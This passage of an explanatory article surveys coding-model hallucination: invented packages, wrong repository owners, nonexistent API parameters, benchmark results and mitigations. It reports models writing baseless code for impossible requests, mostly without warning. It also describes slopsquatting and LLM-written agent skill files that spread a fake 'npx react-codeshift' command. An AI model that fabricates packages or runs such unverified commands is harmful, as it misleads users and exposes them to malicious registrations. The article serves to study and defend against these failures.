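The same arithmetic tells a suggestion system when to stay silent. Suppose that a good suggestion saves a programmer 5 seconds and a bad one costs 45, because the programmer has to read it, accept it, discover the problem and undo the change. Showing a suggestion that has a probability $p$ of being right pays off on average when

$$5p > 45(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{45}{45+5} = 0.9$$

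A suggestion with an 80% chance of being correct loses 5 seconds on average, while one with a 95% chance saves 2.5 seconds. A wrong suggestion loses nine times as much time as a correct one saves, and nine is also the exam penalty for a confidence threshold of 90%.

The confidence threshold for a suggestion depends on how much time an error would waste. Suppose a correct suggestion saves 5 seconds. If the programmer can dismiss a bad one in 5 seconds, any suggestion more likely right than wrong is worth showing. If an agent installs the wrong package unseen and the cleanup takes an hour, the system needs to be about 99.9% sure before acting. A single threshold for all suggestions is therefore a poor design, and a command that runs without review should have a much higher one than an autocomplete suggestion shown in gray after the cursor.

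$p$ is hard to estimate. The model's token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be correct, as with the undefined `max_retries`. Later training can make them less reliable as a guide to correctness. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. To apply a 90% threshold, a system has to compare its scores with the outcomes of past suggestions.

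### Signals for familiar names

Models do contain some information about what they know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the mechanism behind this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, promotes declining to answer. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the first group and allow the model to answer.

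When researchers asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered basketball. When they asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, it declined to answer. They then artificially activated the model's features for a known answer, and it said that Batkin played chess. This is better evidence than a correlation that these features affect whether the model guesses, because activating them changed the answer while the question stayed the same.

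The mechanism also fails when no one interferes with it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall a specific paper of his. The researchers say their tracing method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the same error may have other causes.

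### Requests that no code can satisfy

If familiarity can switch off a refusal, a model should be prone to treat an invented package with an ordinary-looking name as real. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests that cannot be satisfied. Some name something that does not exist, and others ask for something that theory or logic rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. They added 91 solvable requests that differed as little as possible from the impossible ones, and gave all of them to 17 models with downloadable weights.

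The models wrote baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining responses were sound, such as those that silently corrected a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, so excessive caution was not a problem.

One prompt asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`. No such package exists, but `dotenv` is a very popular JavaScript package. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if `dotenv-vault-lite` were real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Across all models, invented npm packages led to fabrication 94% of the time, compared with only 14% for misspelled names of real packages. Familiar parts in a correctly spelled name may trigger the same kind of signal as Karpathy's name did, but Anthropic's study did not cover package names.

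Larger models improved mainly on theory:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This is what we would expect from the argument about arbitrary facts. Textbooks repeatedly explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, and a model can apply that lesson to a new case, but it has no similar lesson for working out whether somebody has registered a name. The comparison is flawed, however, because the researchers ran models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form and larger ones at full precision.

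The wording of the request also mattered. Models fabricated on 64% of requests that asked for an example for internal documentation and on 43% of those phrased as coming from someone learning the language. Each request had only one phrasing, so differences between the requests themselves could explain part of the gap, though the phrasings ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

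About two-thirds of the fabrications came with no warning. In another 19%, the model noted that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Models that fabricated less tended to give these warnings more often, though the correlation is weak. The researchers suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later to act on it, and that software could hold back code whenever the model's text expresses such a doubt. The language model that sorted the responses agreed with a human on 94% of the basic outcomes, but on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time.

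Reasoning helped one model but not another. MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model, had the lowest fabrication rate, 23%, but on 28 of the 361 prompts it reached its output limit before answering. With a limit eight times as large, it finished 23 of those 28. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, fabricated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for a model of the same size without reasoning.

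These percentages come from a test designed to trick models. The user supplies the false name, so the test measures how often a model accepts a false premise, not how often it would invent a name unprompted. The researchers tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### How often current models guess

For closed models, the best current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. The firm published these rates in October and November 2026:

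| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Guessing this often is evidently not a fixed property of language models. A year earlier, Google's leading model had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two versions are not strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 11% or less.

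A model can have a rate of 50% without getting half of its answers wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with the rates in the table, these scores imply that Opus answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

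Opus would therefore score higher on a test that counted only right answers, while Carbon scores higher when each error loses a point. If each error lost 9 points, as in the 90% threshold example, the same answers would give Carbon about +18 and Opus about −90. Either model might answer differently, though, if the instructions stated the penalty.

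## Packages, repositories and citations that do not exist

Researchers can measure how often a model invents package names in ordinary programming. They have it write thousands of everyday programs, then check whether each package it names exists in the registry. A quiz such as AA-Omniscience instead tests models on facts chosen for their difficulty.

### Invented packages in the models of 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, provide the baseline for that year's models. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of them in JavaScript, collecting 576,000 code samples. Half of the tasks were popular programming questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of widely used packages into requests for code.

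Install commands such as `pip install requests` appeared in only 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model directly for package names. They showed the model the code it had just written and asked which packages the code needed. Separately, they repeated the original task and asked which packages would help with it. They compared all the names with January 2024 lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

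The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The researchers ran the open models in compressed form, which may explain a little of the gap.

Asking a model for a list of packages might itself encourage it to invent some. This seems to have made little difference for OpenAI's models, since GPT-4 Turbo also invented 3.8% of the packages in the install commands it wrote unprompted. The method mattered a great deal for two DeepSeek models, but in opposite directions. The smallest invented 27% of the packages in its own Python install commands and 14% overall, while the largest invented 9% in its own commands and 17% overall.

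The researchers also tested some simple explanations for the invented names. Only 133 of the 76,489 distinct names that the models invented for Python belonged to packages that PyPI no longer carries. Confusion between languages accounted for more, with 8.7% of the invented Python names belonging to real JavaScript packages. Hallucination rates were also about 10% higher for questions and packages that had become popular in the previous year, which the models had less chance to learn about. Models that drew on a wider range of packages tended to invent more names, while OpenAI's models kept to a smaller, better-known set of packages.

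### The same names come back

At ordinary settings, an invented package name is often the model's most likely output. Spracklen and colleagues tried three common settings that prevent the system from sampling unlikely tokens, which should have removed many invented names if such sampling caused them. Instead, the rate of invention rose slightly. Raising the temperature did produce more inventions, and at the maximum of 2, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages. But for OpenAI's models the increase was small up to a temperature of 1, and most systems run at or below that.

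In that case the name should come back when someone repeats the question. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs, 39% never reappeared, and the other 18% reappeared in some runs.

The temperature setting may have exaggerated this split. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 51% and its only rival 49% at a temperature of 1. At 0.01, the odds become $(0.51/0.49)^{100}$, or about 55 to 1, and the system picks the likelier token 98% of the time. If the repetition test used the same setting, some names recurred even though they would be only slightly more likely than the alternatives at a temperature of 1.

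Most of the names were not typing errors either. The researchers measured this with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. For example, `request` is at distance 1 from `requests`. They compared each invented Python name with its nearest real package:

| Distance to the nearest real package | Share of invented Python names |
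|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% |

Edit distance counts character changes and ignores recognizable parts, so a name can be far from every real package and still resemble one. The invented package `react-codeshift` plainly combines two real names, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`, yet it is five edits from the first and six from the second. The paper therefore goes too far in suggesting that names at a distance of six or more probably share no theme with any real package. Its figures rule out simple misspelling as the main cause of invented names, but they are compatible with models building names from familiar pieces.

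### A replication with newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models from four companies in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November 2026, Churilov checked the suspicious names against the live registries, using two lookup methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if none of these lookups found it, or if somebody registered it only after the model had produced it.

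| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with at least one invented package | Refusals and responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest hallucination rate per package mention and the lowest per response. It returned no usable code, and so named no packages, for almost a third of the prompts. The published counts imply that it named about 19,600 packages, compared with about 30,200 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate per mention is the one to use when judging how far to trust a package name, while the rate per response is more useful for estimating how many requests will be affected.

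All five rates per mention lie between the 2024 study's 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo and its 5.2% average for commercial models. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stands out. The two studies collected names in different ways, so the similar rates don't establish that commercial models made no progress in two years. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for lists of packages, whereas Churilov took names from install commands and from the import statements that load libraries into a program.

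The prompts used in the replication had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their hallucination rates. On the other hand, GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and the Claude models without extended reasoning, and more reasoning might have prevented some hallucinations. None of the five models is now its developer's newest.

The rate also depended on the task. Across the five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions for the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for tasks a language model had written. Popular questions tend to involve popular packages, so a test that uses only such questions probably underestimates the problem in more specialized work.

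### Correct code that counted as invention

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and a list of 127 names that all five models had invented. The November version withdraws both figures.

The largest error involved import names. In Python, the name in an `import` statement can differ from the name of the package. A program that reads YAML files usually contains the line `import yaml`, but the package is called `PyYAML`. A checker that looks for a package named `yaml` on PyPI and can't find it will wrongly report it as invented. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements for this reason. Churilov now uses a published table that matches about 1,157 common import names to their packages.

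For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 mentions from the count of invented packages, lowering it from 1,394 to 1,098. Of these, 189 were import names of real packages. Another 51 named packages that already existed when the model mentioned them but were missing from the older lists used in the first versions. Another 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name. One was a spelling variant of a real package, and Churilov could not settle the other 11.

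Churilov cut the list of shared names to 104. Of the names removed, 26 came only from correct import statements. The old total of 127 was wrong, because the stored data contained 139 shared names.

Some errors probably remain. The table leaves out rare import names, so a correct import can be counted as invented. This would inflate the rate for Python in particular, and every model did have a higher rate in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. The program that extracts names can also miss invented packages, because it reads only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignores several other installers.

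*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a similar error involving Python's standard library, whose modules, such as `json`, come with the language and don't need to be installed. Treating these modules as packages raised the average measured hallucination rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. This increase of 7.6 percentage points is larger than the total rate Churilov found for any of the five newer models. Churilov also checked for this error and found no cases.

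### Names that several models invent

Most invented names are rare and specific to one model, while the common ones are often shared. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, counting each name once. Counted the same way, the 104 shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 names in Churilov's data, so the two results don't conflict. But the shared names recur often enough to account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363).

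Churilov suggests two reasons why different companies' models produce the same wrong name. The models train on many of the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which call a package by its import name or an informal name. They also extend naming conventions too far. For example, a program that uses Ember, a JavaScript web framework, can import code from `@ember/service`, but Ember supplies that module inside its main package, so a command to install `@ember/service` separately names a package that does not exist.

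Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. Allowing two edits raises the number to 81, but Churilov rejected that measure as uninformative. npm has about 4.2 million package names and PyPI about 857,000, so a name can easily be close to a real one by chance.

Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of the five models by dividing the number of names both had invented by the number of distinct names either had invented. The overlap averaged 22% and did not depend in any simple way on who made the models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, had the most overlap at 34%, while the two Claude models had only 18%.

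Two models from the same family can share many errors. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested a system that passed a request to Llama 3.3 70B when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept inventing packages. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of 85 such requests, and the two often produced the same false names. The paper recommends switching to a different family but does not test this. Churilov's results suggest that switching would not always help, because all five models invented the same 104 names.

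### When somebody registers the name

Slopsquatting is registering a package under a name that models tend to invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's suggestion install whatever the registrant put there. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term in April 2025, according to TechTarget.

Registration can turn a clean failure into a silent one, because the installation then succeeds and a registry lookup finds the name too.

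Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the code in most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so the 25 registrations may not all be attacks.

Churilov could test whether publicity speeds up registration because the list of shared names was accidentally public from the end of April 2026 until November. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% of each. Publication had no visible effect, but with groups of this size, the main comparison could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

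Models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that registries had already removed. The models may have been recalling these packages, though Churilov did not establish where the names came from.

### How `react-codeshift` spread

Once a model has invented a name, people and programs can copy it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the invented name `react-codeshift` to a single change in a public code repository on October 17, 2025. The change added 47 skill files, which are instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A language model had written the files, and they were apparently added without human review. At least two of them instructed agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads a package from npm if it is not already installed, then runs it.

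The name blends two real packages. `jscodeshift` is Facebook's general tool for rewriting JavaScript code automatically, and `react-codemod` is a set of such rewrites for React, a library for building web pages. The commands in the skill files also gave plausible paths to individual rewrites inside the invented package.

By mid-January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained the name, and Eriksen traced all of them to the same source. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. In one repository, the command used a different program, `bunx`, to run the package but kept the false name.

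The 237 repositories therefore repeated one error. Anyone who searched GitHub to see whether programmers used `react-codeshift` would have found many files that seemed to confirm it. A model later trained on those files could also learn the name as that of a real package, although nobody has shown that this happened.

On January 14, Eriksen, who works in software security, registered the name with a harmless placeholder. A package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners and mirrors on its first day and then none. This one had about 74 on the first day and one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, but download counts alone don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command.

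### Repositories with the wrong owner

A package has one name, but GitHub identifies each repository by an owner and a project name, as in `kavishdevar/librepods`. People tend to remember only the project name. If a user tells an agent to clone (download a copy of) `librepods`, the agent has to supply the owner, which it cannot work out from the project name alone.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models get a repository's owner wrong. They tested six models from 2025: two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without tools, the models were each asked 100 times for a command to clone each of 15 repositories. The answers were wrong 92.4% of the time for the ten repositories created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for the five created between 2013 and 2018.

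The errors on recent repositories were also consistent. In 53 of the 60 model-repository pairs, the model never gave the correct owner in 100 attempts. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was wrong 72.3% of the time on average.

Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. A model can't have learned who owns a project created after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, and the recent repositories that models got right all predated the model's cutoff.

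But the comparison overstates the effect of age. The five old repositories each had more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The old repositories probably appeared in the training data far more often than a typical project of the same age. Models might do much worse on an obscure repository from 2015.

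When the models lacked the owner's name, they often repeated the project name in its place. For `librepods`, five of the six models answered `librepods/librepods` 76% to 87% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 16% of the time. Across the ten recent repositories, this pattern made up 46% to 47% of the GPT models' answers, 15% to 38% of the Gemini models' and 10% to 16% of the Claude models'. The guess is sensible because many established projects have an owner of the same name, such as `numpy/numpy`. A model can learn this convention, but it is not reliable enough to identify the owner of a particular project.

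Other answers named a real account that had nothing to do with the project. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned `vibe-kanban` to `anthropics`, the account of the model's developer, in all 100 answers. The correct owner is `BloopAI`. Gemini 2.5 Flash most often named Microsoft as the owner of `DeepTutor`, though in only 9% of its answers. These errors resemble the wrong answers in Ni and colleagues' study, where models often named a well-known thing when they had little information about the subject.

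The clone command fails with an error if the named account has no such repository, but if the account has a different project with the same name, the command downloads the wrong code without an error.

A model can also get a name wrong when the user has given it in full. Spira and colleagues asked a personal assistant called OpenClaw to install a skill whose name starts with "skill". They ran the assistant on GPT-5.4 and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), all from late 2025 and early 2026. In 38 of 40 trials, the assistant dropped the word "skill" and requested a name that was not in the skill marketplace. The researchers blame the marketplace's instructions, which the assistant loads with each request. Those instructions repeat the word so often that the models seem to treat it as filler.

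### With and without a web search

A coding agent with a search tool can look up the owner of a repository instead of guessing. Spira and colleagues studied this in Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They ran 1,500 trials with five recent repositories and several wordings of the request, and 1,381 produced a usable repository name. The agent's clone commands were correct 93.4% of the time (877 of 939) when it had searched the web first and 0.9% of the time (4 of 442) when it had not.

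The agent decided whether to search, so searches were not randomly assigned. Its decision varied with the model, the repository and the wording. If agents searched more often for projects that were easy to identify, for example, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of searching.

The wording is a better test because the researchers controlled it. The table shows how often two of the models searched and how often they chose the wrong repository, averaged over the same five repositories.

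| Request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Changing the request from "clone X" to "print a shell command to clone X" made Gemini stop searching almost entirely, and its error rate rose from 12% to 98%. The same change made Claude search more often, and its error rate fell from 79% to 50%. The change had opposite effects on the two models, but in both cases more searching went with fewer errors. This is good evidence that searching itself, rather than some other effect of the wording, prevents most of these errors.

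Searching doesn't prevent every error. When given a "clone X" request for the repository `antigravity-manager`, Gemini searched every time but still chose the wrong repository in 55% of the trials. Several projects have similar names, and search results don't establish which one the user meant, so the problem is more about choosing the right repository than confirming that one exists.

A search tool also does little good if the agent rarely uses it. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched in only about 15% of the trials on recent repositories. When it produced a usable repository name, the name was wrong 82% of the time. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of trials and made no errors in the 155 trials that produced a usable name.

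### Invented web addresses and references

Models also invent the sources they cite, even when they can search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems, built on models from 2024 and 2025, cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this test, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved. Without the archive check, though, they would have counted many real pages that had gone offline as invented, since 10.1% of the addresses from OpenAI's research agent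 failed to load but only 3.5% had no archived copy. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found invented references in about 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, and in 1 of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit could not establish how many came from language models, since deliberate fraud can also produce them.

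## Functions and parameters that a library does not have

A program can import a real package but call a function or pass a parameter that the package does not have. A registry lookup cannot detect this because a registry lists packages, not the functions inside them. One example is `requests.get(url, retries=3)`, for which the checks a programmer might run give conflicting results.

### One call and five checks

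A function's signature is the list of parameters it accepts. Requests' *Developer Interface*, the library's current reference page, gives the signature of `requests.get` as `get(url, params=None, **kwargs)`. The two asterisks make Python collect any other named arguments into a dictionary, whatever their names. The Requests source code passes those arguments on to the method `Session.request`, which has a fixed list of sixteen parameters. The list includes `timeout` and `allow_redirects` but not `retries`, so passing `retries` makes Python raise an error before the library sends anything.

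The parameter does exist in urllib3, which Requests uses for its connections. Niquests, a library modeled on Requests, also accepts it when a program creates a session.

| Check | What it examines | Result for `retries=3` |
|---|---|---|
| Import check | Whether `requests` is installed and contains `get` | Passes |
| Signature check on `get` | Whether the arguments fit `get(url, params=None, **kwargs)` | Passes |
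| Signature check on `Session.request` | Whether the arguments fit the fixed list | Fails |
| Type checker | Whether the library's type annotations allow the argument | Should fail |
| Running the line | Whether Python accepts the call | Fails |

A type checker reads a program without running it and compares each call with annotations, which are notes in the code about what a function accepts. According to Requests' *Community Updates*, the library has included its own annotations since version 2.34.0, released in May 2026. The annotation on `**kwargs` refers to a list of permitted keywords, so a type checker should reject `retries`. Python ignores annotations when it runs the program, so the signature check on `get` still passes. With older versions, programmers had to install a separate set of annotations, such as typeshed's *Typing stubs for requests*. Without them, a type checker had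 little information besides the open signature.

`get` passes its extra arguments to a function that rejects unknown ones, but other functions may silently ignore them. Suppose the project defines its own `fetch(url, **options)`, which reads `timeout` from the options and ignores the rest. The call `fetch(url, retries=3)` then runs, never retries, and raises no error. Only a check that examined the body of `fetch` could find the mistake.

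The supported way to get retries is to create a session, attach an `HTTPAdapter(max_retries=3)`, and download through that session. This setting allows four attempts, counting the first, which is one more than the programmer wanted. It covers only failures to connect, so it does not retry a download that breaks off halfway. The example in the documentation attaches the adapter only to addresses that begin with `http://`, so a program that copies it gets no retries for `https://` addresses. Code with any of these problems still passes every check in the table.

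### How much static analysis catches

Type checking is a form of static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how well static analysis detects library hallucinations in Python programs written for three sets of tasks. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems that use seven libraries, BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems that use 139 libraries, and Odex has 945 problems that use 79 libraries, though the researchers left out the Odex problems that needed no library. The programs came from Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). The study appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested are much older.

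The researchers counted a library hallucination when a program stopped with one of four errors: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a type error. This broad definition includes modules that exist but were not installed on the test machine, and functions that existed in older versions of a library.

Pyright, a widely used type checker, generally had the highest recall of the static tools. The table shows the share of library hallucinations it flagged.

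| Tasks | Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 75–85% | 39–52% |
| Odex | 26–71% | 30–36% |
| BigCodeBench | 14–24% | 27–44% |

Pyright's recall for errors of all kinds ranged from 16% to 82%, although the paper's abstract gives 70% as the maximum. Pyright also raised many false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error.

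Some of the hallucinations in the table were caught for the wrong reason. The researchers examined 600 of them by hand, 200 from each set of tasks, and checked whether Pyright or a second type checker, mypy, had identified the actual fault. On DS-1000 the tools flagged 57% of the sample but identified the actual fault in only 38%. On BigCodeBench the figures were 23% and 10%, and on Odex 19% and 4%. A flag for the wrong reason can still stop a bad program, but it misleads whoever has to fix it.

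The researchers also judged whether any static tool could plausibly have caught each hallucination, and estimated the upper limit at 77% for DS-1000, 70.5% for Odex and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. Static tools could improve most by following values through a program. For example, averaging one column of a data table produces a different type of object from averaging two, and a tool that doesn't track the difference will miss a call made on the wrong type.

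Static tools cannot catch errors that depend on what the data contains, but the ceiling also reflects flaws in the tests. About a third of the sampled hallucinations on Odex and BigCodeBench arose from ambiguous requests, which often did not state what kind of data the function would receive or return. Better-written tasks might give a higher ceiling.

### Repairs that run and are still wrong

Once a tool has flagged a program, a model can try to fix it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave faulty programs to o3-mini, an early reasoning model, either on their own or with a type checker's report. These are the results for programs by GPT-4:

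| Tasks | Measure | No repair | o3-mini alone | o3-mini with Pyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Runs | 76.8% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| DS-1000 | Correct | 47.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| Odex | Runs | 57.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| Odex | Correct | 35.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| BigCodeBench | Runs | 79.6% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| BigCodeBench | Correct | 46.0% | 47.2% | 46.1% |

On DS-1000, repair with Pyright's report cut the share of programs that crashed from 23.2% to 17.9%. But the share of correct programs rose by only one percentage point, so roughly four in five of the programs that now ran gave wrong results. For an automated system, this can be worse than no repair, because a wrong result is harder to detect than a crash. The repairs worked much better on Odex, where most of the programs that ran only after repair were also correct.

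Pyright's report added little to what o3-mini could do alone, and on two of the three sets of tasks the results were worse with it. The test also favored Pyright, because the researchers attempted repairs only on programs they knew to be faulty. In normal use, Pyright's false alarms would send working programs for repair as well.

The paper concludes that library hallucinations are hard to repair, based on the finding that their share of the remaining errors often stayed level or rose. This is weak evidence, because the share can stay level even when the number of hallucinations falls, if other errors fall at the same rate.

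Another approach is to prevent the model from writing unknown names. The researchers turned library documentation into a grammar, a set of rules for what text can come next, and blocked any token that broke the rules. On Odex, this lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's programs with a library hallucination from 6.0% to 4.4%, but the share of correct programs also fell, from 33.2% to 28.3%. When asked to draw a horizontal stem plot (a chart of points on stalks), the model had used a parameter that the plotting function did not accept. With the grammar, it used only real parameters, but the plot was still not horizontal.

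### Common functions and rare ones

A grammar rules out names that do not exist, but the model still has to know the right one. How well it knows a function depends heavily on how often programmers use that function. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using a test called CloudAPIBench, which has 622 Python tasks that use Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task is an unfinished program with imports, variables and a comment describing the next step, and the model has to write the next call.

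The researchers measured how common each function was by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a very large collection of public code. They classed functions with up to 10 appearances as rare and those with more than 100 as common. They graded each answer by building a dummy function with the same name and parameters as the right one and testing whether the model's call fitted it. This catches invented names, invented parameters and missing required ones, but not a wrong value for a real parameter.

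| Model | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |

The table shows the percentage of calls that were valid. On common functions, the smallest model listed came within ten percentage points of GPT-4o, but on rare functions GPT-4o made more than three times as many valid calls. Of GPT-4o's failed calls on rare functions, 53% called a function that did not exist, 34% used the right function with the wrong parameters, and 13% called a real but unsuitable function. Checking only that a function exists would therefore miss almost half of these errors.

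The test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and other models no newer than that. Later models have probably learned many functions that were new or obscure then, so the percentages are probably out of date. The gap between common and rare functions is more likely to have lasted, because a function's parameters are largely arbitrary facts, like birthdays.

### When documentation helps and when it harms

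If the model has not learned a function, software can put its documentation in the prompt. Jain and colleagues had the model write a tentative call, used that call to search the documentation, added the results to the prompt, and ran the model again.

When the search always found the right entry, StarCoder2 3B's rate of valid calls across all the tasks rose from 41.8% to 86.8%. The list of parameters helped most. The function's name alone raised the rate to only 52.7%, and adding a short description barely changed that. The full documentation raised it to 88.8% but averaged 685 tokens, compared with 53 for the name and parameters.

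Real searches are less accurate, so the researchers also tested a search they had set to find the right entry half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's rate of valid calls.

| Documentation in the prompt | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when the model seems unsure | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

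Documentation improved GPT-4o's calls to rare functions, but it worsened calls to common ones so much that the model did worse overall. When the search found the wrong entry, the model evidently followed it even when it could have called the right function without it. If 95% of its calls to common functions were valid when the search found the right entry, then only about 14% were valid when the search found the wrong one, because the average was 54.6%.

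The setup may exaggerate this effect, because the researchers told GPT-4o to write only the call, which left it no room to reason about whether the entry was relevant. A current agent can read an entry, reject it and search again. Search accuracy also matters, since documentation stopped harming StarCoder2 3B's calls to common functions once the search was right more than about 80% of the time.

The last row of the table comes from a method that consults the documentation selectively. It does so if the function in the tentative call is missing from an index of real functions, or if the model was unsure of any part of the name. The measure of confidence is the lowest probability among the tokens of the name:

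$$c = \min_i p_i$$

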